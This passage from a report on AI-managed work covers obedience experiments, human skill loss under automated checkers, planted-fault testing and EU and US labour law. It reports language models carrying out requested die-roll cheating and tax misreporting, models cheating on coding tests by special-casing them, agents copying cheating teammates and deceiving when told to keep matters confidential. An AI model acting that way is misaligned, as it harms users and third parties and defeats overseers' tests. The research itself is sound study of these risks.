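Such a study would need many planted faults. If a worker catches all four of four faults, her hit rate is 100% and her d′ is infinite. The usual correction, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also uses, adds half a hit to her score and one fault to the total, giving 4.5 out of 5, or 90%. If she misses one, she scores 70% and her d′ falls by about 0.8, roughly twice the decline estimated from the Polish colonoscopy figures. With 40 planted faults, one miss usually changes her d′ by less than 0.1. But planting 40 faults in a few hundred instructions would make faults far more common than usual, and people catch a larger share of faults when faults are common. The researchers would have to spread the faults over months of ordinary work, or test many more workers with a few faults each.

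## What the evidence shows about refusing wrongful instructions

Someone who carries out a wrong instruction may not have noticed that it was wrong, or may have noticed and complied anyway. To study refusal separately, experimenters give instructions that are obviously wrong, such as telling someone to report a six when the die shows a two. Under the rule given earlier, a worker refuses when p × b > c, where p is her confidence that the instruction is wrong, b is how much the harm matters to her, and c is what she would lose by refusing. When the wrong is obvious, p is close to 1, so her choice depends on b and c. No participant in the experiments below risked losing a real job.

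### Obeying a rule for no reason

Many people obey a rule even when they would face no penalty for refusing. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, showed 977 Americans 20 coins on a screen, each worth ten cents. One coin vanished every second, and participants could press a button at any time to keep the rest. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which took 12 seconds, so obeying cost $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule or benefited from it. About half the participants learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the rest learned that another user of the recruitment website had chosen it.

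Participants obeyed the two rules at almost the same rate, 64.3% for ChatGPT's and 63.9% for the person's. The study was large enough to make a gap of more than 6.7 points unlikely. Participants felt much less close to ChatGPT than to the other user (3.9 against 5.7 on an 11-point scale), but this didn't make them less obedient.

Other people's behavior mattered more. Of the participants, 44% said they would follow ChatGPT's rule if at most a fifth of the others did, compared with 66% if more than four-fifths did. A picker who works alone with a headset can't see whether her colleagues refuse an instruction, so she may assume that they all follow it.

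The experiment suggests that c can be above zero without any penalty, because people feel some obligation to follow a rule. But the stakes were low. The coins counted towards a participant's pay only if a random draw picked that task out of four, so obeying cost 30 cents on average. Human researchers also put the rule on the screen in both groups, so some participants may have been obeying the researchers. Since the rule harmed nobody, the result doesn't show how people respond when an AI tells them to do wrong.

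### Unethical orders from an AI supervisor

People seem less willing to follow unethical instructions from an AI than from a human. For *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*, Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2023) ran four experiments with 1,701 people in total. Participants consistently followed unethical instructions less when the supervisor was an AI, including in the fourth experiment, which used real incentives. The gap varied with participants' age and their tendency to comply without dissent.

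Lanz and colleagues explain the gap partly by perceived mind, which is how much people believe a supervisor can think and feel. Their first experiment supported this explanation. The second varied how much mind an AI supervisor seemed to have, and the third did the same with a human supervisor. People presumably take an order less seriously if whoever gives it doesn't seem to understand what it means. If that is right, people may obey AI managers more as those managers become more lifelike.

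It would be tempting to conclude that people are more principled when they deal with a machine. But Xu, Zhao and Yu (2024), in *Ethical behavior recommendations proposed by AI supervisors*, found that people also follow an AI supervisor less when it recommends something good. In six online experiments, participants imagined that they were employees and said how much they would give to a cause. They then read a supervisor's recommendation and answered again. Xu and colleagues measured how far they moved towards it:

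compliance = (final answer − first answer) / (recommendation − first answer)

A score of 0 means that the recommendation changed nothing, and 1 means that the participant adopted it in full.

| What the supervisor recommended | Human supervisor | AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 416 hours a year of environmental volunteering | 0.67 | 0.34 |
| 14,000 steps a day for a disability charity | 0.64 | 0.45 |
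| 5,600 yuan for a colleague in hardship | 1.02 | 0.67 |
| 5,600 yuan for earthquake relief, when the supervisor evaluated everything | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 5,600 yuan for a colleague's sick child | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| 416 hours a year at a children's home | 0.72 | 0.42 |

Most of these gaps are modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. Xu and colleagues attribute them mainly to evaluation apprehension, the worry that someone will think badly of you. In the earthquake experiment, the gap between human and AI disappeared among participants who were told that the supervisor would not take the donation into account. Perceived mind as a whole did not explain the gap, though the part concerning thinking and communicating explained some of it.

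Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that people give less weight to an AI's moral instructions, good or bad. A worker who refuses more of an AI's faulty instructions but also more of its sound ones may have the same d′ as before. This reading is tentative because the studies used different people and requests, and Xu's participants gave away imaginary money and time.

People may give an AI's advice to do wrong as much weight as a person's when they profit from the wrongdoing. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) had 1,817 people roll a die in private and report the result. Reporting a one was worth £0.50 and a six £3, though only one participant in ten was paid. Honest reports would average 3.5. People who read no advice reported 3.98 on average. Those who read advice to lie reported 4.59 if a language model wrote it and 4.58 if a person did. Telling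 them whether a person or a language model wrote the advice made no difference, and advice to be honest had no effect.

An AI's advice therefore seems to serve as an excuse just as well as a person's. Leib's participants kept what they earned by lying, whereas an employee on a fixed wage who follows a wrongful order mostly benefits her employer. A salesperson on commission whose software suggests misleading a customer is in much the same position as the participants.

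Studies give mixed results on whether people obey a robot as readily as a person. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, adapted the psychologist Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter ordered people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. Obedience was very high whether a professor or a robot gave the orders. But only 20 people took orders from each, so even a 15-point gap would be a difference of just three people. An earlier experiment at the University of Manitoba used a merely tedious task, renaming computer files. When a person told them to continue, 86% of participants kept going to the end, compared with 46% when a small humanoid robot did.

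None of these experiments found people more obedient to a machine than to a person. If AI-directed workers do carry out more wrongful instructions than other workers, the penalties and isolation that often come with such work are likelier reasons than any special authority of software.

### The same dishonest request to people and to language models

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people or language models more readily carry out dishonest requests. The requests came from people, not an AI. In the first task, 390 participants wrote directions for reporting ten die rolls on their behalf, knowing that higher reports would earn them more. Another 975 people then each carried out four sets of these directions. For one set, chosen at random, they earned 5 cents for each report that matched what the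 writer wanted.

When instructed to report a six every time, 42% of the people complied fully, compared with 93% for OpenAI's GPT-4. About half of the people reported the die rolls honestly instead. In the second task, 869 people declared someone else's earnings for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. About a quarter declared nothing when instructed to, while language models did so about 60% of the time.

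Two of the ten rolls really were sixes, so someone who reported honestly still earned 10 cents, instead of 50, if that set of directions counted. There was a one-in-four chance that it would, so refusing cost only 10 cents on average, yet many people complied. People complied less in the tax task, where a charity lost money. This fits the idea that people refuse more often when the harm matters more to them, but the two tasks also differed in other ways.

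Köbis and colleagues also tried to make the models refuse. Without any added warning, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the requests for full cheating on the die rolls, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. A general reminder about fairness made GPT-4 mostly refuse, but not the other three. The most effective measure was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's own message, which someone who wants the model to cheat has no reason to add.

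Two other experiments in the study suggest how a wrongful instruction could arise without anyone explicitly asking for it. When people reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest. When they had to give a machine explicit rules for reporting, about 75% were honest. When they could instead turn a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose full accuracy. A business owner can similarly give an AI manager a profit goal, as Andon Labs did with Luna, and leave it to work out the details. If the AI then tells an employee to mislead a customer, the employee may be the first person to see the wrongdoing spelled out.

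### What newer models do

The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models differ widely in tests, but most of these tests measure cheating that nobody requested, so they don't repeat the experiment. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how often 44 model versions cheated on programming tasks, usually by writing code that handled the test as a special case. They cheated in 64% of 2,640 attempts, with rates ranging from zero for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Among Anthropic's models, the rate fell from 80% for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 to 2% for Claude Opus 5 in July. Threatening the models with shutdown made little difference.

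Other AI agents can influence whether some models cheat. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), 45% of DeepSeek V4 Pro agents cheated when a teammate was honest and 98% when the teammate cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in either case, and GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated, without reading its teammate's messages.

An instruction can also lead a model to do wrong even if following it doesn't require wrongdoing. *Trilemma* (2026) put agents built on seven freely downloadable models in a simulated office. When the agents were told to keep a matter confidential, the share that deceived nobody fell from 38% to about 20%. An agent's role may also matter. Burton, in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, describes research in which agents with lower status were more likely to comply with harmful requests. An AI that replaces a junior employee would probably have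 lower status too.

These differences matter if people are expected to check an AI's plans by refusing to carry them out. Suppose a fraud needs five people to falsify one record each. If each has an independent 42% chance of complying, all five will comply only 1.3% of the time. At GPT-4's compliance rate of 93%, all five would comply 70% of the time. Five AI agents that never cheat would make the fraud impossible, so replacing people with AI could strengthen this check or weaken it.

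But the five agents are likely to be copies of one model, and copies tend to make the same choice. Someone who got past one refusal could probably get past all five, whereas they might have to persuade each person separately. Developers may also have a commercial reason to make their models compliant. Köbis argues in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?* that systems that go along with questionable requests may attract more users than stricter ones.

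### From the laboratory to a paid job

In the same interview, Rahwan defends the realism of the two tasks by pointing out that behaviour in the die-roll task predicts fare dodging, skipping work and deceptive selling, and that behaviour in the tax game predicts how people pay their taxes. This is good evidence that the tasks measure something real about honesty. But a task can identify which people are more honest without measuring how many would refuse an order from their boss.

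Wages and the threat of dismissal should make refusal rarer at work. Someone who would give up 40 cents to stay honest might not give up a month's rent. But misreporting a die roll does little harm, and people may resist more firmly when an instruction would injure someone. The laboratory percentages could therefore be too high or too low for a given workplace.

Dismissing people who refuse also changes who receives the next instruction. Suppose 42% of people would carry out a certain wrongful order, and an employer replaces everyone who refuses with new hires who comply at the same rate. After one round of replacements, 66% of the staff would comply, and after two rounds 80%, even if nobody had changed their mind. Experiments that recruit new participants each time do not measure this effect.

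The real shop run by an AI manager, Luna, doesn't fill the gap, because its workers have guaranteed pay and human support. Bernama (2026) reports that Andon Labs' human staff would step in if Luna made an illegal or unethical decision. Luna has also been lenient. The Next Web quotes one of the company's founders as saying that a human boss would probably have been much quicker to fire the employee who kept arriving late.

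The closest study of repeated work for pay is *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025). In it, 382 people did production tasks in the video game Minecraft under a human manager, an AI manager or a combination of the two. The AI gave lower ratings, which cut wages by 40%, but its workers were no less motivated and felt no less fairly treated. They also reacted less emotionally to its ratings than other workers did to a human manager's. Dong and colleagues warn that this could allow "silent exploitation", since anger normally limits how badly a manager can treat people.

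This result fits with Xu's. If people care less about what an AI thinks of them, they have less reason to please it, but they may also take its decisions less personally. An AI manager might then get less cooperation when it asks for something, and less protest when it controls pay. But the experiment didn't test whether people would obey an order to harm someone, which is different from accepting a low wage. Other research on workers' feelings is less consistent. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes one experiment with online workers that found no difference in motivation or perceived fairness between human and AI managers, and five studies in which people under algorithmic management felt lower in status and had more negative emotions.

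Workers may show less of any resistance they have to wrongful instructions when an AI manager seems more human. In Xu's experiment about the children's home, compliance rose from 0.42 to 0.62 when the AI introduced itself as Archie and spoke in the first person, not far below the 0.72 for a human. Employers could go further and use an agent that imitates a worker's own manager. Participants in *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025) thought some workers would feel unable to refuse to deal with such a clone, and suggested a protected right to ask for a human. A clone might also revive the worry about being judged, particularly if the real manager reads its reports.

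None of these experiments followed people for months under the same system. Experience could make workers more obedient, because someone who has followed thousands of sound instructions may stop considering whether to refuse. It could also make them less obedient, as they learn which instructions they can safely ignore.

Real instructions are also less clearly wrong than an order to report a false six. Köbis's participants behaved much less predictably when the directions called for only some cheating, possibly because the directions were ambiguous. Suppose a care coordinator's software tells her to end a patient's rehabilitation after 17 days. She values preventing a wrongful discharge at 3, and the harm to her from refusing is 2 on the same scale. She refuses if she is certain that the patient needs longer, because 3 is more than 2, but she complies if she thinks there is only an even chance,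 because 0.5 × 3 is less than 2.

Her employer could get the second result without threatening her, by withholding the patient's notes or by hiring someone who had never learned to judge such cases. Workers who can't tell whether an instruction is wrong may therefore seem obedient, even if they would refuse one they knew was wrong.

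## Whether employers will keep workers able to check, and what the law requires

An employer can end up with workers who can't judge an instruction, even if it never wanted them to be obedient. Keeping people in practice reduces output today, and the employer needs their skill less often as the software improves.

Gan and Gan modelled this trade-off mathematically in September 2026. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In their model, an organisation's staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker, such as a program that scans software for security holes. Occasionally the checker stops working and the staff have to find the errors alone. The organisation's skill reserve is the staff's ability to detect errors unaided when this happens.

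### How the model works

Evidence that something is wrong comes from what anyone would notice, from the staff's expertise and from the checker. The model adds these up in squared units of d′, the measure of how well someone tells faulty work from sound work:

d′² = 0.25 + K + G

Here 0.25 is an untrained person's contribution, K is the staff's expertise, and G is the checker's contribution, which drops to zero when the checker fails. The terms are squares because independent pieces of evidence add as squares. The staff raise false alarms on 5% of sound work throughout.

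Expertise fades unless the organisation renews it:

next period's K = 0.85 × this period's K + new skill

In the model, workers gain new skill through practice or training. Practice reduces output because people do by hand what the software would do faster. Training costs money, and each extra unit costs more than the last. The organisation chooses the amounts of practice and training that minimise its total cost, including the harm from missed errors. It knows that skill fades, so its choices don't result from complacency.

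Suppose training raises K from 1 to 2. Under the formula, detection rises from 59% to 68% with the weakest checker in Gan and Gan's illustration (G = 2.25). With the strongest (G = 16), it rises only from 99.4% to 99.6%, because the checker would have caught nearly everything anyway. If the checker failed, the same training would raise detection from 30% to 44%. But a working checker has only a 3% chance of failing in the next period, so the organisation gives that benefit little weight.

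The illustration compares three organisations that differ only in their checkers, after each has had a long spell without failures.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | All | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | None | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

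Staff with the best checker are the least able to catch errors without it. When it fails, they miss 78.5% of errors, not much better than the 87.4% that people without special training would miss. They regain most of their lost skill within ten periods because the organisation starts rebuilding it at once.

These figures come from a model whose parameters Gan and Gan chose for illustration, so they don't predict what any real workplace would lose. The direction of the effect is more general, but it still depends on the kind of tool. If a tool makes expert interpretation more valuable, as some do, a better version could lead an employer to invest more in expertise.

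The organisation with the best checker is acting reasonably, because in the long run it misses 8.8% of errors, even counting the periods when the checker is down, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. But its misses are concentrated in those periods. This matters little if errors arrive at random, but a great deal if someone can choose when to introduce them. Gan and Gan point out that a strategic attacker would choose the start of a failure after a long quiet spell.

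A minimum standard would protect against such timing better than a low average would. Requiring the staff to detect at least half of errors whenever the checker fails would cost nothing extra with the two weaker checkers and would add about 15% to costs with the strongest. The staff could also object more readily during a failure. If they were willing to hold up 20% of sound work by mistake instead of 5%, the weakest reserve would detect 50.6% of errors instead of 21.5%.

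### When someone else bears the harm

The results so far assume that the organisation bears all the harm its missed errors cause. With the intermediate checker, an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm keeps an expertise level of 0.57, compared with 2.46 if it bears all of it. Its staff then detect 23% of errors when the checker first fails, instead of 50%.

This would barely show in everyday results. By the same formula, detection while the checker works would fall by seven points, from 91% to about 84%. An inspector who looked only at normal operation would therefore miss the 27-point drop in detection when the checker is not working. In the same illustration, an organisation that bears less than about 3% of the harm never invests in expertise.

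A retailer pays for most of the time its pickers waste on bad routes, so it has some reason to keep people who can spot those routes. A health insurer bears much less of the harm when its software ends a patient's rehabilitation too early, and few patients appeal. If the model is right, employers will keep the least skill where a faulty instruction hurts outsiders. Making employers liable would help, but even the organisation that bore all the harm let its reserve fall to 21.5%.

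### Why retraining comes too late

An employer might plan to retrain people once the software starts to fail. Suppose its staff need an expertise of 1 to meet some standard, lose 10% of it each period, and get nothing from new training for four periods. If they start at exactly 1, they meet the standard for the first decision but then fall to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.729. To meet it for all four decisions they have to start with

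1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.37

or 37% more than the standard requires. Because expertise counts in squared units, the difference in performance is smaller than it sounds. A staff that must still detect half of errors at the fourth decision would have to begin by detecting about 60%.

The buffer grows quickly as training takes longer. With a lag of twelve periods, the staff would need about 3.2 times the required expertise. The buffer shrinks if trainees are already about to qualify, if working without the checker restores skill quickly, or if outside experts can step in. An employer that can safely stop work until the software is fixed may need no buffer.

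### From checkers to managers

Gan and Gan model software that reviews work, not software that directs workers. Their result applies to directed workers only if people who follow instructions gradually lose the skill of judging them. Evidence on skill loss makes this plausible for route planning but not for lifting and stacking.

The employer must also gain less from a worker's skill as the software improves. This happens because better software gives fewer faulty instructions, which is a simpler reason than the one in the model. Suppose training raises the share of faulty instructions that workers catch from 60% to 70%. If 100 of every 5,000 instructions are faulty, workers catch 10 more of them after training. If only 10 are faulty, they catch one more, for the same training cost.

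Directed workers are worse off than the staff in the model in one respect. In the model, everyone knows when the checker has failed, and rebuilding begins straight away. But a headset that starts sending people on bad routes sounds the same as it did the day before, so nobody declares a failure or starts retraining, and the recovery in the table's last column may never happen.

The model also assumes that anyone who detects an error can report it. An employer that punishes objections gets even less from its workers' skill, so it has another reason to let that skill decline.

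### Workers who can take their skill elsewhere

In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) ask which workers a firm would keep in practice. In their model, an AI system does a task better than the worker when it works, but sometimes it fails and the worker has to take over. The firm decides how much of the work to give her. Giving her more lowers output now but builds her skill for later.

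To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the AI completes 90% of a standard workload correctly and the worker alone would complete 50%. Giving her a fifth of the work for one period lowers output by 8 points (0.2 × 40). If that practice raises her rate to 60%, and the AI fails 5% of the time and she takes over, the firm gains half a point in each later period. It needs 16 periods to make up the lost output, even if she forgets nothing. If the AI fails 20% of the time, the firm needs only four.

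A firm whose workers can't leave has only this reason to keep them in practice. Singh and colleagues find that such a firm gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, who have the most to learn. When workers can change jobs, and pay scales stop firms from competing on wages, a firm can also attract people by offering work that builds skill. This work appeals most to people who are already skilled, because extra skill is worth more to them elsewhere. Firms may then shift practice from their least skilled workers to their most skilled.

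If workers respond only weakly to the chance to learn, the firm provides less practice than it would if they couldn't leave. The underlying reason, which the economist Gary Becker gave in 1962, is that a firm in a competitive market can't recover the cost of teaching a skill that any other employer would pay for. Warehouse pickers may be in this position. They have few skills that a rival would pay more to get, and they probably choose between warehouses based on pay and hours rather than on what they would learn about planning routes.

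The two models differ on how better AI affects the need for workers' skill. Singh and colleagues separate capability, meaning how good the AI's output is when it works, from reliability, meaning how often it works. In their model, people only stand in for the AI when it fails, so greater capability does not by itself make a worker's skill less useful. Greater reliability makes her less likely to be needed, but it can also change how much she learns, since people learn best alongside a system that mostly works and occasionally fails. In Gan and Gan's model, people also catch errors while the software is running, so AI that is better at checking competes with them all the time. This is closer to the position of an AI-directed worker, whose check is useful when the software is running but wrong.

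Singh and colleagues also describe Bastani and Cachon's "human-AI contracting paradox". As AI becomes more reliable, paying people enough to stay vigilant becomes so expensive that a firm may prefer less reliable AI.

Employers seem aware of the problem. In a 2026 Boston Consulting Group survey that Singh and colleagues cite, about half of business leaders said they already saw deskilling, and more than 60% expected it to become a real threat within three to five years. Some employers have begun to act. Shell makes early-career employees frame a problem themselves before they use AI. Other organisations require people to handle a minimum number of cases without AI, or to commit to a judgement before they see the software's. But these measures mostly apply to professionals who use AI as a tool.

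### Rules that require practice

Regulators have sometimes taken this choice away from employers. According to Gan and Gan, a licensed operator of an American nuclear reactor must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role every calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. All operators take an operating test every year and regularly practise specified emergencies, on a simulator where necessary.

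The rule for American airline pilots is much lighter. A pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration also encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. A 2016 government audit reported by Gan and Gan criticised the agency for having no way to make sure that pilots kept up this skill and little ability to tell how often they used it.

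The take-offs and landings required of pilots exercise their handling of the aircraft, which the pilots in the simulator study had mostly kept. They do little for navigating without the computer, where those pilots made most of their mistakes. The reactor rule is better designed for checking, because it makes operators rehearse abnormal events and then tests them. Neither rule states how many faults a person should be able to detect, so nobody can say whether the reactor rule's seven shifts a quarter are too many or too few.

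A warehouse could copy the reactor rule with little loss of output. The rule's seven eight-hour shifts are about 11% of a full-time quarter. If pickers planned their own routes for that share of their time and worked 20% more slowly while doing so, output would fall by about 2%. That may still be too much for a company with thin margins, and it is hard to justify if the worst likely result of a software error is that pickers walk farther than they need to. A similar loss would be easier to justify for staff who carry out software's decisions about medical care.

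Practice also has to resemble the checking it is meant to preserve. A picker who plans routes twice a month will learn something about good routes, but she won't learn to check a route she hears one step at a time through a headset, without the order or the weights. She needs that information to check the route, as well as the skill.

### Tests with planted faults

An employer can test whether workers still notice faults by planting some in the work they check. Software engineers have planted faults in programs since the 1970s to see whether their tests catch them, and Mitchell and colleagues recommended the same method for people who supervise AI agents. Gan and Gan suggest having workers check a mix of faulty and sound cases, with and without the software's help, using cases whose answers the employer has already verified.

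Gan and Gan propose testing the same people with and without the software, and also scoring the software alone. If people using the software do worse than their evidence and the software's combined should allow, they may be deferring to it, or they and the software may be relying on the same information. An employer could make a similar comparison for workers directed by AI. If warehouse pickers reject most bad routes in a test on paper but follow them on the warehouse floor, the likely causes are time pressure, fear or missing information, and more training would waste money.

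The main difficulty is the number of cases each test needs. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25 at the level of performance in the illustration. The difference between two such tests has a standard error of about 0.35, so a worker whose d′ really fell by 0.4, as the Polish doctors' may have done, could easily appear to have lost nothing. If the firm averaged the change over 20 workers, the standard error would be about 0.08, and an average decline of 0.4 would be easy to detect. An employer can therefore find out quite cheaply whether its staff as a group are losing skill, but it shouldn't fire or promote anyone based on one test.

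The time needed is manageable. At one minute per case, testing 100 workers twice a year would take about 670 hours, a little over a third of one full-time job. Someone also has to write the cases and check that those meant to be sound contain no faults. If the employer plants faults in live work instead, it has to undo any that workers carry out, so it can't plant faults that are irreversible, such as a lethal dose.

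Workers who repeatedly see the same few kinds of planted fault may also learn to recognise only those kinds. Gan and Gan warn that such tests measure detection of the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. An employer could limit the problem by keeping some kinds out of training and using them only in tests. If workers catch 90% of the familiar kinds and 30% of the others, they have learned to recognise the familiar faults more than to check work in general. Even this comparison doesn't measure whether workers would catch faults that no one in the firm has imagined, which a capable AI with a harmful goal would presumably look for.

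Planting faults in live work could also make refusal easier. A worker who knows that any odd instruction might be a test has an excuse to question it, and an employer who rewards her for catching tests would find it hard to punish her for asking. If she must report the fault through the ordinary channel, the test also shows whether anyone reads the reports.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. At work, these include systems that decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. Amazon's rate tracking would probably count as high-risk. A headset program that sends whichever picker is free along the shortest route might not, although it directs the picker more closely than a performance score does.

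Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by overriding or stopping them and staying aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, an employer that uses such a system must assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The employer must also tell workers and their representatives before putting the system into use.

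The Act lets the employer decide who the overseers are. An employer can appoint a manager in an office, and the workers who receive the instructions need not be involved in oversight. Gan and Gan add that the law does not specify how overseers should stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how anyone should verify that they have. An employer could appoint an experienced picker as an overseer, train her once, and comply for years while her knowledge faded.

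Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective when it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This standard is harder to meet than appointing a person with a certificate, and a planted-fault test would be one way to show whether an employer meets it.

The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties in Articles 14 and 26. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems used at work.

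### The Platform Work Directive

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further, but only for people who find work through digital platforms, such as couriers and ride-hailing drivers. Its rules on algorithmic management give them the right to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

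The directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. Platforms must also have enough people to oversee the systems, and these people need the competence, training and authority to override an automated decision. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. A worker can ask for a review of such a decision, and the platform must answer within two weeks.

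The directive also protects overseers from dismissal or discipline for doing their job. A courier needs the same protection to refuse a faulty instruction, but the directive doesn't provide it. A courier who turns down a dangerous delivery has to wait for a penalty and then contest it. She may win, but she could lose up to two weeks' income before she gets an answer.

The directive also creates a rebuttable presumption of employment, according to the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe*. In certain circumstances, the law treats a platform worker as an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. This part of the directive may help her more, because employees usually have much stronger protection against dismissal than contractors do.

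Most platform workers can't yet rely on any of this. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as the three countries with the necessary laws. About half of the other 24 were debating theirs. The fourth country was probably Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) lists with the other three among its topics. Around 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Stawiska also reports that unions fear some governments will use the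 new laws to weaken workers' existing protections.

### A proposal for everyone else

Pickers and clerks with ordinary jobs fall outside the directive. The Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act with a chapter on algorithmic management, which could extend some of the directive's rules to them. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, wrote on 30 November that Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree to it.

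Aloisi and De Stefano argue that existing law leaves large gaps. The AI Act covers only software that meets its definition of AI, and many scheduling programs may be too simple to qualify. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, limits some fully automated decisions, but a system can protect workers' privacy and still set them impossible targets. These gaps are pressing because ordinary employers are adopting such systems quickly. In an EU survey from October, 42% of small and medium-sized companies said they already used AI or algorithmic management.

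The two want employers to assess a system's risks, including risks to workers' autonomy, before installing it and throughout its use. They also want independent human review and a duty to suspend harmful systems. The duty to suspend would strengthen human checks the most, because it would require employers to act on well-founded complaints about the software itself. Under the directive, a courier can get her account restored even if the faulty rule that closed it stays in place.

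Aloisi and De Stefano would also give unions the right to bargain over a system's introduction and design, since workers who hear about it shortly before it arrives can't change much. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting the workers preserved the productivity gains and improved the jobs. Three firms are too few to show that this would work generally. But bargaining is the most likely way for workers to get things that no statute would specify, such as a headset that gives the weight on the lorry, or a weekly shift in which pickers plan their own routes.

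### American state law

California has gone furthest among American states in regulating software that disciplines workers. SmarterArticles' commentary *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, the law bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a human must first corroborate the system's output. A companion law, AB 1883, bans workplace surveillance tools that infer emotions or collect data from the brain.

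The commentator objects that the scoring continues as before and that the human reviewer may have only the software's numbers to go on. The objection is even stronger when a worker has refused a faulty instruction. Suppose a care coordinator in California keeps a patient in rehabilitation longer than the software projected, and the software recommends a warning for the coordinator because she missed her target. A manager checks the record, finds that she did miss it, and confirms the warning. The manager has corroborated the output, but nobody has checked whether the projection was right.

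An older Californian law deals with the instructions themselves. Since 2022, large warehouses there have had to tell workers their quotas and, on request, give them 90 days of their own speed records. Employers may not discipline workers for missing a quota that left no time for breaks or using the toilet, or that conflicted with safety law. New York, Washington and Minnesota have passed similar laws. The speed records would have been useful to the Amazon workers whose scanners logged their time wrongly. But these laws cover how fast people work, so they don't help a picker who thinks her route makes no sense.

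### Rights to refuse

Employees in most rich countries can already refuse some instructions, whether the instructions come from a person or from software. A 1989 EU directive protects workers who leave their workstation because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger. American federal rules, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1980, protect employees who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. This protection applies only if they had no time to call in an inspector and, where possible, first asked the employer to fix the problem.

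These rights suit a sudden danger, such as a burst pipe, better than harm that builds up through many small instructions. A pace of work that will injure someone's back over two years is a serious danger but not an imminent one. Asking the employer first is also harder when an app assigns the work and there is no human to contact. Both sets of rules protect employees, so a self-employed driver who leaves the app's route to avoid a hazardous road generally can't use them.

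Workers have some protection if an instruction is unlawful and not just dangerous. California bans employers from retaliating against an employee who refuses to take part in breaking the law. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people, including contractors, who report breaches of EU law in areas such as transport safety, public health and consumer protection. Companies with 50 or more workers must have a channel for such reports and, within three months, tell the person who made the report what they have done about it. This process could stop a fraud, but it is too slow to stop an overloaded lorry from leaving.

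A worker can use any of these rights only if she knows that the instruction is dangerous or illegal. The rights make refusing less risky but don't help her tell whether something is wrong, so they don't protect against a courier unknowingly delivering a sealed box that is one part of a harmful plan.

### Which steps the law protects

The rules protect the four steps of a check very unevenly.

| Rule | Noticing | Judging | Refusing or reporting | Being heeded |
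|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor operators' licence rules | Practice with abnormal events | Regular practice and a yearly test | – | – |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers only | Overseers only, with no rule on keeping their skill | Overseers only | Overseers can override or stop the system |
| Platform Work Directive | Workers get information about the system | Overseers only | Overseers can't lose their job for overriding; only a human can suspend a worker | Human review of decisions about the worker |
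| California's SB 947 | – | – | A human must confirm some penalties | – |
| Warehouse quota laws | Workers learn their quota | – | Workers can miss an unlawful quota | – |
| Rights to refuse dangerous or unlawful work | – | – | Serious danger or illegality only | – |
| EU whistleblower directive | – | – | Breaches of certain EU laws only | A reply within three months |

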